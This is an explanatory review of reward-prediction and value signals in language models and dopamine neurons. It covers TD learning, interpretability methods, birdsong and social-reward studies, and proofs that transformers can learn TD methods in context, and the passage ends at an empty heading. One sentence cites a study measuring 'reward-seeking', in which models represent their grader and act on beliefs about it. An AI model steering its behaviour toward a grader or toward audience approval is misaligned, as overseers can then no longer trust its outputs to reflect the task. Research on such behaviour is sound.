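# Value and reward-prediction signals inside transformers, and whether they could track audience reactions

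## What are value, reward and prediction error, and where could they sit in a transformer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time, and people or other programs often score the result. In reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from scores, value is an estimate of how well things will turn out from here on, and prediction error is the correction to that estimate when events go better or worse than expected. Since 2024, several research groups have found numbers inside language models that behave somewhat like one or the other, mostly in mazes, simple games and mathematics problems, where the score is points or a correct answer. Whether such numbers could also track an audience's reactions is much less clear. A model that predicts how a reader will react to its answer might also register a prediction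 error about approval when the reader reacts better or worse than predicted.

### Reward, value and the error between them

Reinforcement learning describes a learner moving through a series of situations, called states. In each state the learner acts and then receives a single number, the reward, which scores what just happened. A chess program typically gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. Because rewards can come late, the learner must consider the sum of all future rewards. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step after that, and 0.81 if it comes two steps after that.

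The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards the learner can expect from that state onward, given how it behaves. A chess position with an extra rook has high value even though it earns no reward.

Learners rarely know true values, so they work with estimates and correct them as they go. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the correction as the temporal-difference (TD) error:

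δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. For example, a program might solve a mathematics problem in three steps, with γ set to 0.9. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Value before | Reward | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds a promising substitution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.22 |
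| The algebra gets tangled | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.44 |
| The final answer turns out right | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0.4 = +0.60 |

The last value is 0 because nothing follows the end of the problem. Two of the errors occur on steps that bring no reward, because a change in expected reward is enough to produce an error. The reward of 1 produces an error of only 0.6 because the estimate was already 0.4. If the program had been certain of success, the same reward would have produced no error. Neuroscientists call this kind of signal a reward prediction error, and the textbook account is that many dopamine neurons carry it.

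Discounted back to the start, the errors sum to 0.22 − 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.31. The first estimate was wrong by exactly this amount, since it was 0.5 and the reward, discounted the same way, was worth 0.81. Sutton and Barto prove that the two amounts are equal whenever the value estimates stay fixed during the episode. They also point out that the error in a state's estimate is only available one step later, once the next state and reward are known. For a language model, this means that an error about a sentence cannot show up until the model has processed what came of it.

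The TD error formula can mean a target (reward plus discounted new estimate) minus a prediction, or the difference between two successive predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that these interpretations can differ when a deep network does the estimating. With language models, a researcher can also obtain a TD error by subtracting one value reading from the next, even if the network never performs that subtraction.

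### What a transformer does with a text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 8,192 entries and passes through 80 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token's position draw information from earlier positions in the text; a mask blocks anything later. A feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector: each computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing the insides of language models, write one layer as

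x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + feed-forward(x(l) + attention(x(l)))

leaving out some rescaling steps. The vector that builds up in this way is the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) spells out the consequence: the final vector is the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added, so information written early can survive to the end. From the final vector at the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

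Reinforcement learning terms fit this loop fairly well. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Value is then the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from that state. Many reinforcement learning systems have a separate component that only outputs value, but a plain transformer doesn't. If it estimates value at all, the estimate has to be in the residual stream or in the blocks that write to it, in whatever form training produced.

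Computing a prediction error requires comparing the current value estimate with an earlier one. A feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it cannot make this comparison alone. Attention has to bring in the earlier estimate, or the information needed to rebuild it, and a later block could then do the subtraction.

### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) had a language model answer questions, scored the answers, and trained a small estimator to predict the score from the model's internal vectors at each token. Training minimized the estimator's squared TD errors. If such a probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about the score that can be extracted. But as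 Zhang and colleagues warn, high accuracy does not show that the model uses this information, and in some cases the probe learns the task itself instead of detecting what the network already represents.

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to name the quantity in advance. They are designed for the fact that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder converts the vector x into a list of feature strengths, typically 16 to 128 times as long as x, using a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec. Training penalises both bad reconstruction and large totals of feature strength, so only a few features are active at once. One feature in Zhang and colleagues' survey pushes the model's output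 toward tokens such as "Food" and "food", so researchers read it as a food feature. A value feature's strength would rise and fall with the prospects of success.

In steering and removal, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its behaviour. Steering adds some amount of a direction v to the residual stream. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes this as h′ = h + λv, where λ sets the amount. Removal deletes a direction, a feature or a neuron. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, such interventions test whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, but only on the kind of input the researcher tried.

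Steering along a direction and removing it can lead to different conclusions about its role. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small language models walk through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carries the walker to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, a message announced the destination three steps ahead. The researchers computed a direction from the average difference between activations after good and bad outcomes. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, they steered along this direction by about as much as a bad announcement normally shifts the activations. This changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. They then removed the direction in runs with an announcement. The share of moves that differed between good and bad announcements only fell from 31% to 30%. Steering along the direction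 had some effect on behaviour, but the model's normal response to the announcement hardly depended on it, at least at the one layer and token where the researchers intervened. The information may have taken another route through the model.

### Three things that go by the name of reward

"Reward" can mean a number used in training, a number mentioned in a text or, loosely, an estimate inside the network. Much confusion about language models comes from switching between these meanings.

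During training with reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. In preference training, the scores stand for what people like. The model need not receive this reward as input, and no reward is computed after training stops. A model can also act in ways that reliably get high reward without representing reward or reasoning about it, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent the grader and let beliefs about it guide what they do.

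A reward can also appear as text in the model's input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a game in which it chose left or right, moved to an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, chose again, and then read how many points it had won. The points were ordinary text and the weights stayed fixed, so the model learned anything it did about the game by processing the transcript. Li and colleagues' maze also puts the reward in the text, with opening instructions that specify which tile adds fifteen points and which subtracts fifteen.

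An internal estimate is a pattern in the activations that rises and falls with expected reward. The reward could be points described in the text, the score a training grader would give, or something vaguer like whether things are going well. Training reward and an internal estimate can be connected. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov rewarded and punished language models in a maze built to have no emotional associations. They present evidence that the training recruited an existing representation of whether things are going well or badly for the system, judged by what it is trying to achieve. If that is right, training did not have to create an estimate from nothing. But the training reward and the internal estimate are still separate, and finding a value estimate in another model would not by itself show what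 that model's training rewarded.

Training a probe introduces another number, the label. When researchers train a probe to predict whether an answer will be correct, they choose correctness as the reward. If the probe predicts well, the activations carry information about correctness, but the network may not use correctness as a reward in any sense.

### Reward prediction error and next-token surprise

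Every language model first trains on a different kind of prediction error. At each position in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p. This −log p, called the surprise, is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. Because language models are trained to reduce surprise, finding traces of it inside one would be expected.

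Surprise is never negative and doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. Suppose a testing program is about to print "passed" or "failed", with a reward of 1 for passing, and the model puts the chance of passing at 0.9. If "failed" appears, the surprise is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and the TD error is −0.9. If the model instead puts the chance of passing at 0.1 and "passed" appears, the surprise is again 2.3, but the TD error is +0.9. Unusual wording can also cause a lot of surprise with little TD error. If the model puts the chance of passing at 0.9 and the program reports a pass in Latin, the surprise could be very large, but the TD error is only +0.1.

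In ordinary data, the size of the TD error tends to rise and fall with surprise, because both are large when an outcome is unlikely. A feature that follows only the size of the TD error may therefore be tracking surprise.

Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that value, at least, is separate from next-token prediction. They used one probe for eventual correctness and another trained on next-token prediction, and picked out the 1% of entries in a layer's vector that mattered most to each. The two sets overlapped by 0.7%, close to the 0.5% they give for chance. Setting the value entries to zero, in one early layer at a time, cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the next-token entries left it at 76.4%. This difference is hard to interpret, because entries that a model can lose without losing accuracy are a weak stand-in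 for whatever it uses to predict the next token. Xu and colleagues also caution that the value entries may overlap with ones that simply hold unusually large numbers.

A signal can have the exact form of a TD error without concerning reward. If a count of visits replaces the reward, the same calculation can be used to learn which states tend to follow which. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a random walk through a network of named points, with no score in the text, and found features that correlated strongly with this kind of TD error.

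## What do dopamine neurons signal, and do they respond to an audience?

Dopamine neurons are cells, mostly in the midbrain, that release dopamine into regions involved in learning and choice. Many send fibres to the striatum, a region that helps select actions. The idea that they signal a TD error has held up well for almost thirty years, though researchers have disputed it. Whether they also respond to an audience is a newer question. The best evidence comes from songbirds, while the main human studies use brain scans or behaviour, neither of which measures dopamine.

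### The burst, the shift and the dip

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reviewed recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the burst followed the light instead. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come. The dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing to see or hear in between, so it must reflect an internal prediction of when the juice was due.

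All of this follows from the TD error. Suppose the light puts the animal in state A, the animal moves to state B a moment later, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Every value starts at 0, and γ is 1. After each step, the learner adds half of the error to the value of the state it just left. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of waiting for it stays at about 0.

| | Error when the light comes on | Error during the delay | Error when the juice is due |
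|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Trial 3 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Trial 4 | +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| After many trials | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | +1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and only state B gains value. On the second trial, reaching B is an improvement, so part of the error appears one step earlier. The error keeps moving back until it reaches the light, where it stops because nothing predicts the light. In Schultz and colleagues' simulation, two cues came at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60, and the response moved to the first cue. They predicted that real neurons trained on a sequence of two lights would respond only to the first light, and that their firing would dip if the second failed to appear.

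The predictions of TD theory depend on what counts as a state. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the burst returned, but a dip at the usual time appeared only when the juice was late. The theory predicts a dip after early juice too if the value estimate stays high. It predicts no dip if the animal treats early juice as the end of the trial, because the estimate then drops at once. TD theory does not specify which of these an animal does.

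The recordings also showed how little information the signal carries. Neurons responded similarly to a piece of apple and to juice. Air puffs to the hand and drops of salt water did not produce the same bursts. New and attention-grabbing stimuli did, but usually only for the first few presentations. Schultz and colleagues describe the output as a single number that indicates whether an event was better or worse than predicted. They note that an animal that learned from this number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

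### How settled is the TD account?

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed the best-known rival to the TD account, a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this model, animals look backward from a reward to work out which earlier events preceded it more often than expected by chance, whereas in TD learning they predict what usually follows a cue. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) explains that dopamine in the ANCCR model signals whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one.

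An experiment with extra rewards separates the two accounts. Contingency is traditionally defined as the probability of reward with a cue minus the probability without it. Extra rewards at other times raise the second probability, and so lower contingency, whether or not they have a cue of their own. Hennig, Matias and colleagues found that uncued extra rewards reduced both mice's dopamine response to the original cue and the licking that anticipated its reward, while extra rewards with their own cue reduced neither. This result conflicts with the traditional contingency account and with ANCCR. A TD model can explain it because uncued rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so the original cue marks a smaller improvement. But the explanation again needs a suitable assumption about states, in this case about how the animal represents the time between trials.

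*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. The researchers used pulses of light to trigger dopamine release from fibres in part of the striatum, instead of giving the mice water. One odour preceded the pulses on 75% of trials and another never did. Over training, five mice developed a dopamine response to the first odour, a weaker response to predicted pulses, and a dip when the pulses failed to come. Three control mice did not. The effects were small. The odour response and the dip were about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

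The odour also came to activate striatal neurons that have the D1 dopamine receptor. These neurons behaved like a value estimate, because they responded to the predictor and not to the dopamine itself. Campbell and colleagues therefore used seven patterns of light to activate D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned no task. If value jumps up, stays there and then falls, a TD error should show a burst at the start, stay slightly below zero in the middle, and dip at the end. The middle is negative because γV − V is negative whenever γ is less than 1. Dopamine release followed this pattern. A model with one TD step explained 81% of the variation in held-out data, and extra steps did not improve it. Fixing γ at 1 made the fit substantially worse. The best estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier study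 had found 0.56, and another about 0.9.

This is good evidence that mouse brains contain wiring that can compute a TD error before any training, but weaker evidence about how mice learn in ordinary life. Campbell and colleagues did run one test with real water, using a drug to silence the same part of the striatum. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to predicted water but not to unpredicted water, as expected if the region supplies the prediction. Still, Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist whom Mesa interviewed, wanted evidence that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. Namboodiri told Mesa that the results do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference in value between the current state and the previous one.

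Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine drives learning by signalling prediction errors or by making the reward itself seem more valuable. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a new experiment that favours the prediction-error explanation.

Dopamine can ramp up gradually as an animal gets closer to a reward, which looks more like a value signal than an error signal. Campbell and colleagues point to evidence that the ramp follows the rate of change of a hidden quantity, which would make it a TD error. For example, if value goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which also form a ramp. But a learner with accurate predictions should have no such errors left, so this interpretation needs some reason for them to persist after training. The shape of a ramp alone therefore can't show whether the signal is value or error.

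Dopamine neurons are also less uniform than the early recordings suggested. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80% of them responded in the typical way, and that different neurons responded alike. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), Schultz still described a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex. But dopamine in the tail of the striatum may help animals learn about threats, and release in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the lower striatum, has properties of value. Campbell and colleagues found the TD computation at all three striatal sites they tested, so many dopamine neurons may perform similar computations on different inputs. If so, some of them might receive information about other animals.

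### Birdsong with and without a listener

Male zebra finches sing both alone and to females, and they practise their song without getting food for it. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded 125 neurons from 26 finches in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. A computer detected one syllable of the song and played 50 milliseconds of song-like sound over it in just under half of the renditions. To the bird, the syllable would have seemed to go wrong.

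Seventeen neurons responded to these errors, including 13 of the 14 neurons shown to project to Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song. Firing dropped by 75% on average after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, firing rose by 77% just after the moment when the distortion would have come.

Gadagkar and colleagues then distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20% of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second, so clean renditions should give errors of +0.49 and +0.2. The observed bursts were 67% and 22%, which is not far from that ratio. The dips fit less well. Distortion should give errors of −0.51 and −0.8, but the drops in firing were 59% and 63%, with no significant difference between them. Gadagkar and colleagues note that dopamine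 responses to disappointing rewards also scale weakly. Part of the reason may be that a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

When the researchers played clean and distorted songs to birds that were not singing, the activity of the same neurons did not differ between the two, so the distortion was not simply an unpleasant noise. The birds seem to have been comparing their own singing with an internal standard, with no audience present. The signal also affects later song. In experiments summarised by Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025), stimulating these neurons' endings in Area X during high-pitched renditions of a syllable led birds to sing it higher, and disrupting dopamine there impaired changes in pitch.

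In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (2023), Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues compared male songbirds singing alone with males singing to a female. They used fluorescent sensors to measure dopamine release in Area X, in 19 brain hemispheres from 14 males. Their error score was the difference in release between clean and distorted syllables, scaled by its usual variation. It averaged 7.4 when the males sang alone and 3.4 when they sang to a female. The neurons' electrical activity showed a similar reduction. Thirsty males were also less likely to fetch water while courting, and their dopamine response to a light that signalled water shrank.

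The female's calls drove dopamine during courtship. Zebra finches use calls as friendly feedback that supports bonding. On the same kind of scale, a call during the male's song produced an average response of 4.5 in Area X, compared with 1.9 for a call while he was silent. In a nearby part of the striatum outside the song system, the average response to calls during song was only 1.9. Knocks, distortion sounds and recorded female calls from a loudspeaker had no reliable effect, so the response was not to sudden sounds in general.

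This comes close to a dopamine response to an audience's reaction, but it does not establish an approval prediction error. The calls were natural, so the researchers did not control how strongly a male expected each one. An error signal should be smaller for expected calls and should dip when an expected call doesn't come. The results would also fit a response that depends only on the call and the song, regardless of what the male expected. However, the same pathway carries errors scaled by expectation when the male is alone, which gives some support to the error interpretation.

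Singing to a female may also have longer-lasting effects. *Social Modulation during Songbird Courtship Potentiates Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons* reports that excitatory inputs to dopamine neurons strengthened after males sang to a female, but not after they sang alone. The social contact in that experiment may have been unnaturally intense, so the effect could be larger than it would be in a finch's normal life.

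### Company for mice, approval for people

Researchers have done more to control expectation in mice, though the reward in those experiments is company rather than approval. Solié, Girard and colleagues (2022), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity encodes social interaction and promotes reinforcement learning*, trained mice to press a lever that opened a door to another mouse. Early in training, 38% of the recorded neurons increased their firing when the other mouse was accessible, and 18% did so at the lever press. Later, 17% did so when the other mouse was accessible and 33% at the press. On trials where the press unexpectedly gave no access, firing still rose at the press, then dipped between about two and six seconds later, when the mouse would normally have had company.

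These responses match the classic pattern seen with juice, but the reward is contact with another animal. The researchers identified many of the neurons by their firing patterns, so the sample may include some that do not release dopamine. To test whether the activity matters for learning, they silenced dopamine neurons as mice went to meet their partner. Lever pressing increased over the sessions in control mice but not, on average, in mice whose neurons were silenced, and 70% of the latter pressed less than before. Xie (2022) varied how strongly mice expected contact with pups and also found dopamine signals that fit a reward prediction error.

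A mouse may value another mouse for its warmth, smell or novelty, without any sense of being liked. Individual neurons in Solié and colleagues' study also differed in which kind of contact they responded to most. When the mice met freely, 53% of neurons increased their firing during mutual contact, but only 7% did when the recorded mouse only received contact.

Human studies test responses to approval much more directly, but they measure dopamine less directly. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people as they gained money or a good reputation. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum. This overlap is compatible with a common dopamine signal but doesn't demonstrate one, because the scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises with many kinds of neural activity. The striatum receives a lot of dopamine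 but also many other inputs, and two rewards can activate the same small region without activating the same cells.

In a follow-up, Izuma (2009) scanned 23 people while they chose between donating ¥500 and keeping it, sometimes in front of observers. Activity in the lower part of the striatum was especially high before people donated in public and before they kept the money in private. The activity came before any reaction from the observers, so it looks more like expected reward, including approval, than a prediction error.

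In 2017, Geert-Jan Will and colleagues tested for the error by scanning volunteers' brains as they learned whether strangers liked them and regularly rated their own self-esteem. The ratings fitted a model in which self-esteem changes with the difference between expected and received approval. These differences also correlated with activity in the lower striatum and a neighbouring part of the frontal cortex. This is the most direct human evidence for a prediction error about approval, though it too relies on measurements of blood flow.

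Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million social media posts by over 4,000 people and found that a reward-learning model, with likes as the reward, accounted for the timing of posts. This suggests that people adjust to approval roughly as animals adjust to food. But the study measured only behaviour, and many mechanisms could produce the same posting times, so it can't show which brain signal is responsible.

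### What carries over to a transformer

The formula and the general method of varying expectation and reward separately both carry over to a transformer, but the mechanism carries over much less. Schultz and colleagues wrote that to build and use a TD error, a brain needs a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward, and a place to add the two. It also has to deliver the result to the areas that make the predictions, in a way that controls plasticity (changes in the strength of connections between neurons).

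A deployed transformer could in principle do everything on this list except the last part. Dopamine neurons release dopamine widely, and it changes synapses. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers a user, so a signal in its activations cannot strengthen or weaken any connection. Training does change the weights, but any prediction error the training algorithm calculates need not appear in the activations. When Xu and colleagues write of "dopamine neurons" in language models, the term can describe a similar pattern of activity but not this effect on learning.

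Schultz and colleagues suggested that dopamine's error signal could also guide the next choice directly, a role that fits a transformer better. In the simplest version, an animal continues with an action while the error is positive and picks a new one at random when it is not. This rule accounted for how bees forage among flowers with variable rewards. A language model could do something similar through attention, without changing its weights. For example, if a step in a proof went worse than expected, the model might try a different approach. It could also revise its expectations within a single conversation, as Llama did in Demircan and colleagues' game.

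The temporal-difference (TD) circuit in Campbell and colleagues' mice was in place before the mice had learned anything. In a plain transformer, any such circuit would have to come from training and might differ between models. The mouse circuit therefore gives little reason to expect one in a language model.

It is also hard to know in advance which reward a signal tracks. Nathaniel Daw, another neuroscientist whom Mesa interviewed, said it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. In the finches, dopamine in Area X followed the quality of the song when the male was alone and mostly followed the female's calls when he was courting. A researcher who recorded only solitary males would have had no reason to suspect the response to calls. Similarly, experiments that test language models only on mazes and math problems could miss a response to users.

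## Can a transformer compute prediction errors from the text it is reading?

A language model with fixed weights can still improve at a game as it reads more of the transcript. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when the improvement comes from rewards that appear in the input. Prediction errors are one way to learn from those rewards. A proof shows that a transformer can compute them, and small transformers trained to estimate value end up with nearly the same weights as the proof uses. The evidence for language models trained on ordinary text is less direct. Llama 3 70B contains features that follow TD errors fairly well and affect its play. The researchers who found these features did not trace how the network computes them.

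### One layer, one round of learning

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) worked out by hand the weights of a transformer that estimates values from a record of experience. Its input is a matrix with one column for each step in the record. The column for a step from state s to state s′ contains the features of s (numbers that describe it), then the features of s′ multiplied by γ, then the reward. A final column contains the features of the state whose value the transformer has to estimate, with zeros underneath.

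Suppose state A leads to state B with reward 0, and B ends the episode with reward 1. A has the features (1, 0), B has the features (0, 1), and γ is 0.9. To ask for the value of A, the researcher enters this matrix:

| | Step from A | Step from B | Question about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Discounted features of the next state | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom entry | 0 | 1 | 0 |

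The layers change only the bottom row. At the start, this row holds the rewards, which are also the first TD errors because every value estimate is still 0. Attention then matches features between columns, so that an error at B lowers the bottom entry of every column that starts at B and raises the entry of every column that leads to B by 0.9 times as much. With a step size of 0.5, the error of 1 at B lowers B's entry to 0.5 and raises A's entry to 0.45. A learner would have these same TD errors after raising V(B) from 0 to 0.5. The question column accumulates the negative of A's value, and the network's output flips the sign.

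In general, V(s) is w·φ(s), where φ(s) stands for the features of s and w is a list of weights, one per feature. Wang and colleagues prove that each layer has the same effect as the update

w_new = w + (α/n) Σ [r + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)] φ(s)

where the sum runs over the n steps in the record, α is the step size, and the square bracket contains the TD error. This is a batch version of TD(0), the basic form of TD learning, which uses only the value of the very next state. For the two-state example, leaving out the division by n, the layers produce these numbers:

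| | V(A) | V(B) | TD error at A | TD error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.3375 | 0.125 |
| Correct values | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An animal would have to go through A and B many times to learn these values, but the transformer reads about them once, and each further layer does another round of learning on the same record. The effect of the reward moves back one state per layer, so V(A) is still 0 after the first layer. If every state has its own feature, as here, a three-layer network can't carry that effect more than two steps back from the rewarded state.

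A transformer can use generated steps in place of additional layers. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper, proves that a single layer can perform one TD update, add the new weights to its input and repeat. The generated steps are lists of numbers, not sentences.

### What training adds to the proof

Constructing weights by hand shows only that suitable weights exist. Wang and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in each layer, on thousands of small value-estimation tasks. The tasks came from Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning, but with random transition probabilities, rewards and features. Training adjusted the network to improve its value estimates, without constraining how it computed them. After 4,000 tasks, the learned weights closely matched those constructed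 in the proof, apart from their overall scale.

The same architecture can also run a rival method called residual gradient, which adjusts the new state's value as well as the old one's. Training consistently arrived at TD instead, except when the features or the transition probabilities were the same in every task, presumably because the network could then store much of the answer in its weights. Ordinary text is far more varied than those tasks, though predicting most of it does not require value estimates.

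Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) prove in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that these weights are among the best possible solutions to the training problem, and that the error in the network's value estimates approaches zero as the number of layers grows. Training might therefore find these weights, but the proof does not guarantee it, and other solutions may be equally good. The proof also assumes an unusually convenient input, which lists every state once along with its average successor.

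So far the network only estimates values and does not choose anything. To choose, a learner can keep a separate value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). In Q-learning, the TD error becomes

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can carry out a smoothed version of this update, which approaches ordinary Q-learning as the smoothing shrinks. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), transformers trained to reproduce two other standard methods, SARSA and actor-critic, did so accurately over long runs on 100 new tasks. That result is less surprising than the one from Boyan's chain, because the training targets already contained the methods.

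### What linear attention leaves out

The original proof uses linear attention, in which the match between two columns directly sets how much one contributes to the other, and this contribution can be negative. Standard transformers first apply a softmax, which makes the contributions positive and scales them to sum to 1. The hand-built network needs negative contributions because an error at B has to lower some entries and raise others.

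Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, get around this by moving the minus sign out of the matching step. Their network keeps the reward, the discounted next value and the current value in separate rows, and a later matrix combines them with the signs +, + and −. Each state's value then changes by a weighted sum of the TD errors in the record, with more weight on errors at similar states. Their proof that the values become accurate requires almost all attention to fall on visits to the same state, more than 95% when γ is 0.9. When they trained a three-layer version, the pattern of signs emerged, but only once attention was already fairly concentrated. They also built in part of the solution, including a fixed step that copies each state's value into the column before it.

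*One for All* (2026) gives a similar proof for another non-linear transformer. Wang and colleagues report that TD learning also emerged when they trained softmax transformers and when they used tasks based on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing problem.

A bigger difference from language models is the order of reading. In all the examples above with A and B, the column for A receives information from the column for B, which comes later in the record. A language model's mask blocks this, so the model would have to do the calculation at a later token, perhaps just before its next choice. It would also have to assemble each step from separate words, since "You pick Left", "You see an orange" and "You get 5 points" don't arrive in one column. These differences don't make TD learning impossible for a language model, but the proofs don't show that a model trained on text would learn it.

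### A two-step game in Llama

Demircan and colleagues were the first to report TD-like signals in a language model trained only to predict text. In their two-step game with the Apple and Orange states, only the second move earns points. Llama 3 70B played 100 runs of 30 episodes each. The researchers chose random moves for the first seven episodes of each run so that the transcript contained a range of outcomes. After that, the 70B model often found the best moves, while the 8B version stayed at about chance. The prompt described Llama as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", which may have encouraged this kind of play.

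The researchers then fitted several simple models to Llama's choices. The negative log-likelihood adds up how surprising the choices are under each model, so a lower value means a better fit.

| Model of Llama's choices | What drives a choice | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Immediate and later rewards | 2729 |
| Myopic | Immediate rewards only | 2864 |
| Repetition | How often Llama made the same choice before | 5745 |

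The repetition model did worse than chance. The gap between Q-learning and the myopic model was much smaller, at 1.35 per run, though a paired test across the runs gave p = 0.001. A small gap is expected because the two models differ mainly on the first move of each episode, where the myopic model does not favour either direction. Q-learning also fitted better than a "look-up" model, which favours the actions Llama took in its best-scoring episode so far.

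To look for the signal itself, Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's layers. They recorded activations at the word "pick", just before each choice. A feature in layer 34 best matched the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model, with a correlation of 0.58, so TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. When the researchers changed the rewards or the layout of the game halfway through a run, the feature jumped much as the TD error did.

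The match is looser than it may sound, because the TD error here was averaged over the last four moves. The researchers chose four because it fitted well. The feature could therefore reflect how well recent moves have gone rather than how the last outcome compared with expectations.

Setting the TD feature to zero before each choice made Llama score significantly worse and play less like a Q-learner. Removing a different feature from the same layer, the one least correlated with TD error, did not make its choices less like Q-learning. This control is fairly weak, because that feature might have little to do with the game. A feature that was as active during the game as the TD feature would have been a stronger control. In another test, multiplying the TD feature by −10 made features in later layers match both the Q-values and the TD errors less well, which suggests that those layers make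 some use of the TD feature.

The published version of the study adds results from two other models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither played the two-step game as well as Llama, yet both had features that correlated with TD errors about as well as Llama's did, so a model can apparently have a TD-like feature and still play poorly. The study doesn't report the effect of removing these features from either model, so it is unclear whether the models use them.

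### Predicting someone else's moves

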